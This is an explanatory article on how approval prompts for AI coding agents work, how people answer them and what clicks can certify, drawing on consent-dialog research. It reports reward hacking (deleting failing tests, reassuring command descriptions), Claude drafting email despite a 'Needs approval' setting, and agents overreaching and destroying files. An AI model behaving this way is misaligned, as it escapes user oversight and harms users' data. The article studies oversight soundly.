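# How approval prompts shape what an AI agent learns is acceptable

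## Approval prompts and the uses made of a click

An approval prompt is a message an AI agent shows when it pauses to ask a person to allow or refuse a proposed action. An AI agent here is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as editing files, running commands, sending email or operating a web browser. Coding agents made these prompts familiar to programmers, and assistants with access to a person's email or files use them too.

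A user usually answers an approval prompt with one click or keystroke. That answer can let a single command run or become a rule that covers later commands, and a developer can also collect it as data for training the next model. A hurried click may work well enough for one of these uses but badly for another.

### Where the prompt interrupts the agent

A language model by itself only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request, instructions and a list of available tools into one text and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as listing the files in a folder. The harness runs the call, adds the output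 to the text and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of rounds.

The approval prompt appears after the model has written out the exact tool call it proposes and before that call runs. LangChain, which publishes a library for building agents, documents a typical mechanism. The software checks each tool call against a policy the developer has configured. If the policy requires review, the software pauses the run, saves the state and waits for a decision.

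Products differ in which calls they stop for approval. In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs read-only commands without asking but prompts before most commands that could change something. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies more on a sandbox, an operating-system limit on the files and network connections a command can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the usual preset lets Codex edit files and run commands freely inside the project folder but requires approval to reach outside it or use the network. The same harmless command can therefore trigger a prompt in one product and run without one in the other.

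### One command, several answers

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent changes some code and then proposes to run `npm test`, the usual command for running a JavaScript project's tests. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code reproduces the approval prompt for this command. The prompt shows the command, a short description of its purpose and four answers. The programmer can approve the command, approve it and choose "don't ask again" for commands matching `npm test *`, approve it and switch the session to auto mode, or refuse.

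A plain "yes" runs the command once. If the agent proposes it again ten minutes later, the prompt comes back.

Choosing "Don't ask again" creates a standing rule that permits future actions. Claude Code writes the rule to a settings file and applies it in every later session in that repository (the project's folder under version control). An asterisk in the rule stands for any text, so a person who looked at `npm test` has also permitted `npm test` with any arguments. The command runs whatever script the project's configuration file lists under "test", so later edits to that file, including the agent's, can change what the approved command does.

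An approval can last for one action, for a session, or indefinitely. In Claude Code, approvals of file edits expire when the session ends. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code offers all three durations, according to its *Manage approvals and permissions*. "Allow Once" is the default, a second choice lasts for the session, and "Always Allow" survives a restart. The user can also limit the permission to an exact command or a single file, or extend it to every command that begins with the same words or to a whole folder.

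The option to switch to auto mode lets a model, instead of a person, allow or block the agent's later actions. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for Claude Code sessions in the terminal and in Visual Studio Code, so programmers who want to answer the prompts themselves now generally have to choose manual mode.

A bare refusal leaves open whether the command was dangerous, pointless or badly timed, and a comment or an edit narrows that down considerably. If the programmer answers "no" to `npm test` without a comment, Claude Code normally stops and waits. If the programmer adds a reason, the software passes it to the model, which carries on with the task. Some products also let the person edit the action before it runs, for example by cutting the command down to a single test file. Anthropic's toolkit for developers calls this approving with changes.

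Finally, a person can approve a whole plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes up what it intends to do, and in most sessions the software blocks edits to the source code until the person agrees. The person can rewrite the plan, send it back for more work, or approve it and still review each edit. They can also approve the plan and turn on auto mode in one step. The person is judging a description of the work, before most of the commands that will carry it out exist. Those commands may include `npm test`, along with commands that weren't in the plan.

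### Three uses of the same click

The simplest use of a click is to authorise the action on the screen. The click is more a decision than a piece of evidence, because the programmer is entitled to decide what runs on the machine. The decision may be a poor one, but it applies only to that command.

Authorising similar actions later also requires deciding what counts as similar. The person may pick a scope from a menu, or the software may propose a pattern like `npm test *`. In both this use and the simpler one, the click is a permission signal, meaning it is used to decide what the agent may do, now or later. Neither use changes the model. "Always allow", for example, adds a line to a settings file. Anthropic explains that Claude Code, not the model, enforces the permission rules, so written instructions affect what the model attempts but not what the software allows.

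Within a session, the model can still react to earlier answers because the harness resends the conversation with every query. Codex also includes a message about permissions in that text, and Bolin notes that it adds another whenever the user changes the approval mode. An agent may therefore behave differently after a refusal without having learned anything lasting, because the effect ends when the text leaves the conversation.

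The remaining use of a click is in training, where a developer treats it as a label or reward for the agent's behaviour when updating the model or its control software. Updating the model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. The click then affects what the next model does for every user, including in projects the person who clicked has never seen. Many products use approvals only as permission signals, so clicks in those products don't change the model's weights.

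Public policies only partly show where that happens. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from April 24 the company would train on interaction data from individual users of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opted out, with business and enterprise customers exempt. GitHub's fuller account of the change lists data that can be included, such as outputs the user accepted or modified and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, but the list does not mention answers to permission prompts. Anthropic's *Data usage* policy permits training on consumer sessions, including those in Claude Code, when the relevant setting is on, and excludes commercial customers by default. It does not specify whether an approval inside such a session is ever used as a label, and a company can train on a transcript without using the clicks in it.

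Developers can also use clicks to test a system without training it. To test its automatic reviewer, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user intended. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, these cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or where it was flagged afterwards.

### Training a model on human judgements

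The best-known method for training a model on such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, the model produces two or more answers to the same request, a person marks the best one, and training makes similar answers more probable. Ratings of single answers can also be used, and so in principle can clicks on an "accept" button. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) covers two of the main algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation adjusts the model in small steps to increase its reward, while direct preference optimisation trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

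People cannot rate every output that a model produces during training, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human ratings and score each answer. A common formula sets the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer at 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the difference between the two scores. A difference of 0 means even odds, and a difference of 2 means about 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores fit people's recorded choices, and it fits careless choices as readily as careful ones because the two look alike in the record. Approval clicks are hard to use for this training because the person saw only one command, not two, and because refusals are scarce. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, so a model could predict those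 answers with 97 percent accuracy by always forecasting approval.

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. A coding agent that earns reward when all tests pass can delete the failing tests. If the reward is a person's approval, an agent can exploit cases where people approve actions that are not acceptable. Reassuring descriptions of risky commands might get more approvals than accurate ones, and training would then reinforce the reassuring ones, even if the agent had no intention to deceive. Developers commonly penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, which limits the problem but does not fix a faulty measure.

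### How permission systems treat the answer

Even when an approval is never used in training, the permission system still has to interpret it. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions, then examined five commercial agents. They focused on individual settings because the right permission depends on the person. For example, one traveller may want a specialist booking service to receive their passport details, while another wants nobody to have them.

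Twelve of the 21 research proposals reduce what users must specify. Six accept permissions written in ordinary language, five predict them from context, and one predicts them from a limited set of the user's past choices. Only three ask the user to judge actions while the agent runs. Two of those, IsolateGPT and GAAP, convert each answer into a policy and apply it to later requests, while the third, Prudentia, asks again for every request. Two other proposals update their policies from the user's decisions to allow or deny, and the user cannot prevent or undo the update. Michael and Roesner object that this assumes a single decision holds in all future circumstances, which it may not. The objection has some force against any product that turns clicks into rules, though a rule is less risky if the user can see and delete it.

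The researchers tested the commercial agents with new accounts. They granted access to a test email account or a local folder, set tasks under each available setting, and then revoked the access to see whether the revocation worked. The products tended towards two extremes. Some gave users a great deal of control but prompted them constantly. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, for example, required approval for every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to grant it in advance. Other products rarely interrupted users but gave them little control. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no permissions to set and opened Gmail without asking.

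The Claude chatbot showed both tendencies under a single setting. With email drafts set to "Needs approval", it sometimes created a draft without an approval prompt, and the browser's log marked the action as requiring none. When asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from the user's request. The researchers reproduced the behaviour on at least three occasions in June and July 2026. They could not inspect the closed software, and a model's explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence of what the code did, but the log entry is stronger evidence. Codex's automatic reviewer was more visible to users. It was a setting they could see, off by default, though they could not enable it for only some tools.

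An automatic reviewer also has to interpret clicks, since it must work out what the user's earlier answers cover. When Anthropic's engineers examined dangerous actions that their reviewer had wrongly allowed, they found that it had usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action before, and the engineers commented that "one approval isn't a pattern". Yet writing a standing rule from one click, or using that click as a training label, treats it as a pattern. When does a click support the inference that this kind of action is acceptable?

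## How people answer agents' approval prompts

Approving an action is evidence that it was acceptable only if the person would probably have refused an unacceptable one. Product logs are rarely enough to tell, because they record the person's answer but no independent judgement of the command. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which can observe millions of Claude Code sessions but has a stake in the result because it makes the automatic reviewer it compares with human approval.

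### Approval rates in ordinary use

People approved 97 percent of Claude Code's prompts in August 2026, up from the 93 percent Anthropic had reported in March. Anthropic acknowledged that most of these prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, but saw such a high rate as a sign that many people click reflexively.

The approval rate alone does not show whether people refuse the right requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and five of them are unacceptable. A reviewer who refuses exactly those five approves 99.5 percent, while someone who approves everything without reading it approves 100 percent. Claude Code's users refuse about 30 requests in 1,000, more than the perfect reviewer in this example, but they may still be approving unacceptable ones.

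Neither post gives the share of requests that users should refuse, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers a rough indication. Of the 998,481 tool calls it analysed from customers' agents, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The indication is rough because Claude classified the calls, the sample included calls that no person had to approve, and users may want an irreversible action. Even so, harmful requests are probably rare, in which case careful and careless reviewers both approve nearly everything.

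The rise from 93 to 97 percent is just as hard to interpret. People may have become less attentive, or newer models may have proposed fewer bad commands. Anthropic also launched auto mode in March, so some users stopped answering prompts, and those who kept answering them may have differed from those who stopped.

Anthropic also compared commands with plans. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, but 3 percent of individual permission requests. However, a plan usually appears near the start of a task, when the person has just written the request and is still at the keyboard. The plan is one of several possible approaches, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes. A command is a small step in work already under way, and dozens more may follow.

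The two dialogs also expose different mistakes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65 percent, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 54 percent named a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34 percent mentioned a risky or destructive command. Developers can see a wrong direction in a plan but often not in a single command, so the gap between 39 and 3 percent reflects the timing, frequency and content of the dialogs as well as their design. Still, it shows that Claude Code's users will readily refuse some of what the agent proposes.

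### An experiment with planted commands

A researcher measuring attention needs requests whose correct answer is already known. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The swap changed only the text on the screen, so nothing dangerous could run.

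The testers refused 143 of 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and the other counts in this comparison were calculated by subtraction.

| | Automatic reviewer blocked | Automatic reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught very little that the software reviewer missed. They refused about 15 percent of the commands it blocked and about 5 percent of those it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

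Testers also did worse later in a session. They refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic reviewer's rate stayed flat. This is what one would expect from approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person answers many prompts. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether it assigned the timing at random. If testers who clicked through prompts quickly were more likely to reach 50 than those who read them slowly, that would account for part of the fall. Fatigue also cannot explain all the approvals, since about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session.

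The test environment may have made people less careful. Salerno, Gao and colleagues surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 82.2 percent said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. A tester who believes a machine holds nothing of value can reasonably approve a command that would be reckless on a company's server.

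Other features of the study could have raised the catch rate. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, and the planted command was meant to be obvious. The 13.6 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often programmers catch dangerous commands in their own projects, and the true rate could be higher or lower. The result is still strong evidence that people answering a series of prompts can approve a plainly bad command most of the time. Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused safe commands. A full comparison needs that rate, because a reviewer could catch every dangerous command simply by blocking everything.

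The experiment also measured how people typically review, and a careful person may do far better. Anthropic reported in its March post that the automatic reviewer had let through 17 percent of the 52 real cases the company had collected to test it. It said that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The August result does not contradict this, but it suggests that few people review that carefully for long.

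Evidence from real projects supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and rates among flagged sessions are a poor guide to rates across all sessions.

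People who have thought about permissions in advance can also approve overreach, meaning agent actions outside what the user asked for. In one condition of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote their own rules, then personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

### When people turn the prompts off

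Many users set rules that reduce the number of prompts they see. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands, the typed instructions that run programs. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent allow everything run through an interpreter such as Python or Node, but it is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. Anthropic treats the two kinds of rule as practically equivalent because an interpreter runs whatever code it receives. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of Codex users among its own staff allowed every command beginning with "python".

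A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Anthropic also reports that 62 percent of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, though someone who stops the prompts for `npm test` gives up much less control than someone who turns them all off. The 97 percent approval rate covers only the prompts that people still see with these rules and modes in place.

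Experienced users let agents run without approval prompts more often. In the February analysis, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, a share that rose to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people also have more to interrupt when an agent runs without prompts, and those who stayed for 750 sessions were probably different from the start than those who left.

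If Anthropic is right, a person who approves prompts carelessly may still be supervising the agent. They may click through a prompt, watch what happens and stop the agent a minute later. A system that collects only the click would record the action as accepted and miss the correction.

Some damage can't be repaired by supervising an agent after it has acted. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a flaw without demonstrated harm. The data was permanently lost in 40 percent of the cases where the researchers could tell whether the user had recovered it. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output.

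Zhong and colleagues counted the user's review as a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the person had switched to automatic approval, which programmers call "YOLO mode" (for "you only live once"). The researchers attribute this to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 of the 105, the prompt gave the person too little information to judge the action, and a few reports fell into both groups. The reports show how approval fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because a user who refuses a destructive command in time has little reason to post about it.

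### Fatigue, hurry and trust

Researchers can use surveys to ask people why they clicked as they did, although respondents may misremember or flatter themselves. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher.

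In the interviews, one person had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. A third complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. None of them was expressing a considered wish for the agent to have the permission.

Developers who review code carefully do not reliably review approval prompts with the same care. Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of agent action, and 64 percent of their respondents often approved at least one type without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the share was 61 percent, compared with 67 percent among the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers can inspect code after the agent has written it, but they have to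 answer an approval prompt in the middle of other work and predict something that hasn't happened yet.

Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but other differences between the groups could explain it. The survey took place at one point in time, so it cannot show that learning about incidents makes people careless. The researchers acknowledge that approving without close review can be sensible for a familiar, low-risk action, but 21 percent said they often did so when an agent asked to read passwords or other sensitive files.

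Something similar may happen when people review finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, and the share of reviews in which they requested changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. This could be habituation, a weaker response to something a person has seen often, which researchers have long studied in security warnings. But the reviews also took longer, which skimming alone would not explain. The extra time may have been spent waiting in a queue, and better code from the agents could also have raised the approval rate.

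Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated clicks on "allow" should not, by themselves, count as evidence that a person wants the same decision made automatically in future. Of their respondents, 31.8 percent said they watched an agent less closely once it had performed reliably, which can be reasonable. But a tired person and a person with well-founded trust leave the same record of approvals, so the conclusion holds even if many of the clicks reflect real trust.

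Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several of Codex's requests during a debugging session. Codex then stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether this was consistent with the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that products let people distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. For instance, someone who refuses access to a password file may also object to any other way of getting the password.

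### Commands that people cannot judge

Reading a prompt carefully helps only if it contains enough information for a decision. Zhong and colleagues give the example of the short command `python3 setup.py`, which, like `npm test`, runs code stored in a file that the prompt doesn't show. Longer commands can be hard to understand because they contain too much detail. In another example, Codex asked permission to run a dense shell script whose only lasting effect was to replace a word in one file. It also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a general command for editing files in place.

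OpenAI also observed that some users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, and named lack of expertise and fatigue as causes. These need different remedies, since a break can restore users' attention but won't help them know what is inside `setup.py`. Anthropic's experiment mainly tested attention, because its planted commands were meant to be recognisable as dangerous. People may do even worse when the danger is in a file that the prompt doesn't show.

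Wu and colleagues found that one habit, inspecting diffs, was associated with closer review. A diff shows the lines that a change adds and removes. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without a close look, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. General conscientiousness could also explain the result, but then one would expect careful code reviewers as a group to do better too, and they did not. The finding is a correlation from a survey that tested many relationships, so it is a reason to test clearer prompts but does not prove that they work.

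### Whether agents erode the skill of reviewing them

Fatigue may wear off overnight, but a gradual loss of skill might not. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents slowly weakens the abilities that supervision requires. They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. The more work a machine handles, the less its operator practises it, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare case that the machine gets wrong.

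Applied to coding agents, the argument starts with programmers losing touch with how a project fits together as they delegate more of its code. The agent meanwhile produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so programmers fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent summary or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Commands then become harder to judge just as the agent begins to attempt more consequential ones. Someone who learns to program with agents may never learn to judge those commands at all.

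The paper argues that people's adaptation to search engines does not show that they will adapt to agents. A search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise during a plan that is already running. The paper also argues that better explanations and logs help but do not solve the problem, because they still rely on the judgement that heavy use of agents may weaken.

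The paper argues a position and contributes no new measurements. Some of its evidence comes from other activities, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model's help. That does not show that programmers judge commands worse after a year with an agent. The decline in Anthropic's experiment does not show it either, because it appeared within single sessions, too quickly for anyone to lose a skill. The higher interruption rate among experienced Claude Code users even suggests that some people get better at noticing when to step in. A direct test would give rested programmers the same set of safe and dangerous commands before and after months of using an agent.

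Mitchell and colleagues also connect poor review to reward hacking. Training on a tired person's approvals could favour confident summaries and plans that are quick to skim, which would make careless approval even easier. They accept that training on human preferences can have a place in oversight, but only if developers check the approvals against an independent measure of review quality. They propose planted errors as one such measure, and Anthropic's dangerous prompts worked in much the same way.

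## What consent dialogs show an approval to certify

Websites, phones and browsers had consent dialogs long before coding agents had approval prompts. Researchers have run large experiments on those dialogs, often by showing different people different versions of the same question. These experiments can separate things that an approval log doesn't distinguish, such as whether a person read a request and whether they wanted what it asked for.

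### From pressing a button to wanting it again

When a programmer approves `npm test`, someone reading the log might base any of the following claims on that click, listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What it means for `npm test` | Condition of informed consent |
|---|---|---|
| A person pressed the button | A human answered, not a script or a default setting | None yet |
| The person saw the text | They read the command before answering | Disclosure |
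| The person understood it | They knew it runs a script stored in the project | Comprehension |
| The person wanted this action | They meant to run the tests, not just to clear the screen | Intentional authorisation |
| The person had a real alternative | They could refuse at a tolerable cost, and knew it | Voluntariness |
| The person would want similar actions later | They would give the same answer tomorrow, for other tests | Met only if they authorised that wider scope |

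The conditions in the last column come from medicine and research ethics. A doctor must disclose the relevant facts, and the patient must understand them, decide voluntarily and authorise the treatment. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp gave an influential philosophical account of this in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). On their account, a person gives informed consent in the full sense by intentionally authorising something, with substantial understanding and free of other people's control. A person who authorises something takes responsibility for the decision and gives someone else the authority to carry it out, which is more than going along with a proposal.

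Faden and Beauchamp contrast this with consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules. A signed form can be valid under a hospital's rules even though the patient misunderstood the operation and so never authorised it in the full sense. An approval log records consent of this institutional kind, because the software runs the command after any "yes", whatever the person had in mind.

The claims in the table don't form a strict sequence. A programmer may be free to refuse and still not read the command, or may want the tests to run without knowing what the command does. But a failure near the top usually weakens the claims below it, because someone who never saw a request can hardly have understood it.

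Consent can be recorded even when nobody pressed a button. European law requires consent to be a clear, affirmative act. Yet when researchers scanned cookie notices on 680 popular British websites in 2019, about a third of the sites accepted less than that. Some counted scrolling or closing the notice as consent, and 17 percent counted the visit itself. In a separate check of 1,426 sites, 12 percent sent a consent signal before the visitor had made any choice. The Claude chatbot similarly inferred permission from a user's request and created an email draft without an approval prompt.

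### Whether people see what they approve

In 2011, Android phones listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation, and the owner could accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues met 25 Android owners in a coffee shop and asked them to install a coupon app on their own phones while thinking aloud. The researchers did not say they were studying security. Of the 24 people in the final count, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but ignored it, and ten did not know it existed.

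Four people out of 24 is weak evidence for a percentage, but a separate online survey gave almost the same result. Of 308 Android users, 17.5 percent said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. People may exaggerate their caution in a survey and may behave oddly in front of an interviewer, so the agreement between the two methods makes the result more credible.

Three of the ten people who ignored the list said they used to read such lists but had stopped. One woman had worried about apps that asked for her location until she noticed how many did. About 90 percent of apps showed a permission warning, so the warning did little to distinguish one app from another.

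This looks like habituation, and brain imaging suggests that it starts very early. Anderson, Vance and colleagues showed people the same warnings repeatedly while scanning their brains with functional MRI. Activity in visual areas fell sharply for security warnings and less for pictures of ordinary software. The researchers concluded that habituation is a natural consequence of how the brain works, not of laziness or carelessness. In a later paper, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found a dramatic drop by the second time a person saw a warning. The drop was smaller for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time they are shown.

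People can recognise a familiar image correctly at a glance, so less visual activity does not necessarily mean worse decisions. A three-week field experiment with 102 students tested decisions directly. Every weekday the students installed and ranked three apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. The researchers told them to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and the students had to pass a quiz on those permissions before starting.

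At the start, the students rejected 87 percent of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55 percent, while those whose warnings kept changing appearance rejected 76 percent. Ignorance of the rule is an unlikely explanation, given the quiz. Some of the decline may have been a reasonable response to experience, because the students had installed forbidden apps for weeks without visible harm, and each refusal meant finding another app. But both groups had that experience, and the researchers had assigned students at random. The 21-point gap is therefore good evidence that repeating the same design made people worse at applying a rule they knew.

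These students saw fewer than five warnings a day. A practitioner described a pace of one click every ten seconds to Salerno and colleagues, and at that rate a coding agent's user would pass that number within a minute. In a related five-day laboratory experiment, people's eyes settled on a warning less often each time it was shown. Their attention partly recovered overnight but still declined over the week.

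Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. In an online experiment, *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) found that people used to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a security warning that appeared only once, and were less likely to obey it. The effect depended on how similar the two messages looked and felt, and the researchers ruled out fatigue as the cause. A 2025 paper with the same main title reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment on the same effect. The results suggest that people can be deeply habituated to a warning they have never seen, even if they could easily tell it apart from a notification when asked. Giving warnings a distinct look, or requiring a different kind of response, reduced the effect.

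This matters for approval prompts because an agent usually uses the same dialog to ask about dangerous and harmless commands. A programmer who has approved `npm test` forty times has practised ignoring the dialog that the agent would also use to ask about deleting a database. The professional testers who approved most of Anthropic's planted commands were in much the same position, though that experiment did not isolate the effect of the dialog's appearance.

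### Warnings that people heed

People do not ignore every dialog. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) used anonymised reports from Chrome and Firefox to study how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings. Some warnings were for sites that distribute malicious software, some were for phishing sites that imitate real ones to steal passwords, and some, known as SSL warnings, were for sites whose identity the browser could not verify. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked through to reach the site.

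| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Unverified identity (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People turned back from most of the warnings about malicious software and phishing. They were using their own browsers, with their own passwords and files at risk. Earlier laboratory studies had found SSL warnings much less effective, but in one of them more than 40 percent of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through. Any study of approval prompts in a test environment could have the same problem.

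The warnings that people heeded most were also the most reliable. Almost every malware or phishing warning was correct, but a harmless, badly configured website could easily set off an SSL warning, so clicking through one was often reasonable. Approval prompts are more like SSL warnings, since most of the commands they show are harmless. They also lack some of what makes browser warnings hard to ignore, such as being rare, filling the page and being worded to discourage people from continuing. A coding agent's prompts are frequent and fairly neutral, and refusing one holds up the person's own work.

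Chrome users clicked through SSL warnings about twice as often as Firefox users, although both browsers were warning about the same kind of problem. Chrome's warning took one click to dismiss and Firefox's took three, but Akhawe and Felt doubted that this mattered much, because extra clicks had no such effect on the other warnings. The picture of a policeman on Firefox's page and the word "untrusted" in its title probably contributed. Chrome also blocked all access to some important sites with faulty certificates, so its figures left out cases in which people might have been most careful. They estimated that this could explain up to 15 points of the 37-percentage-point gap.

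Another explanation is that Firefox remembered an exception by default, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Suppose a person encounters two sites that trigger warnings, leaves one and visits the other nine times. Firefox would record one refusal and one click-through, a rate of 50 percent, while Chrome would record one refusal and nine click-throughs, a rate of 90 percent, for the same behaviour. Approval rates for coding agents are misleading in the same way, because a product that offers standing rules leaves some of the easy approvals out of its statistics.

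Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning to visually promote the safe choice, and the share of people who heeded the warning rose from 37 to 62 percent. A dialog's design can protect people, but it can also change their answer without changing what they know, which makes the answer harder to treat as a considered judgement.

### Reading without understanding

Felt and colleagues also tested whether people understood Android's permissions. Each survey respondent saw three permissions, drawn at random, and selected what each one allowed an app to do. Of the 302 people who answered all three questions, eight got all three right. On average, people answered 21 percent of the questions correctly.

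An answer counted as correct only if the person selected every correct option and no wrong ones, and about half the answers contained at least one correct option. Many people had a rough idea of what a permission did but misjudged its limits. For example, Android listed the permission to place phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money". Thirty-five percent of respondents correctly said it allowed calls, but 32 percent thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card. The people who made this mistake seem to have relied on the large heading instead of the smaller label that described the permission.

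People who said they had looked at permissions during their last installation answered only 30 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 19 percent for everyone else. Getting people to read more may not be enough. In an online experiment with 183 people, a reworded agreement and a version with highlights led more of them to open a service's terms and privacy policy, but did not seem to improve their memory of what they had agreed to.

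A website can disclose everything in its cookie notice and still have no reason to think that anyone understood it. On the British websites in the 2019 scan, the descriptions of the companies that would receive a visitor's data averaged about 8,000 words, which would take half an hour to read. In a different experiment, visitors to a German shopping site typically answered its cookie notice within eight seconds. An agent's prompt can have the opposite problem and show too little. The command `python3 setup.py`, for example, is so short that the user can't tell from it what will happen.

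Programmers probably understand shell commands better than the general public understood Android permissions, and they see those commands in projects they know, which may matter. When Felt and colleagues asked people in the coffee shop to explain the permissions of an app they had recently used, about a quarter showed competent, if imperfect, understanding. The two tests are too different to compare directly. The Android results are better evidence that people can read a prompt without understanding it than of how often programmers do so.

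### Whether people wanted what they accepted

Clicks on cookie notices are a poor guide to what people want, because changing a notice's design without changing its question can greatly change the answer. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) altered the cookie notice on a German shopping site and recorded how more than 80,000 visitors responded. One version listed purposes such as analytics and marketing, each with a checkbox. Among visitors who either accepted or declined everything, 84 percent accepted when the boxes were already ticked, compared with 0.16 percent (about two people out of 1,239) when the boxes were empty.

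Most visitors evidently pressed the button without changing the boxes, so the website's designer had in effect chosen the answer. Neither figure is a good estimate of what people wanted, because the high one includes people who did not bother to untick the boxes and the low one leaves out people who had no objection to cookies but did not bother to turn them on. Data from Cookiebot, a company that supplies cookie notices, shows the same pattern across 2,000 websites, with 99 percent acceptance when the boxes were ticked in advance and 6 percent when they were not. The owners of those websites chose their own designs, so the German experiment is better evidence of cause and effect.

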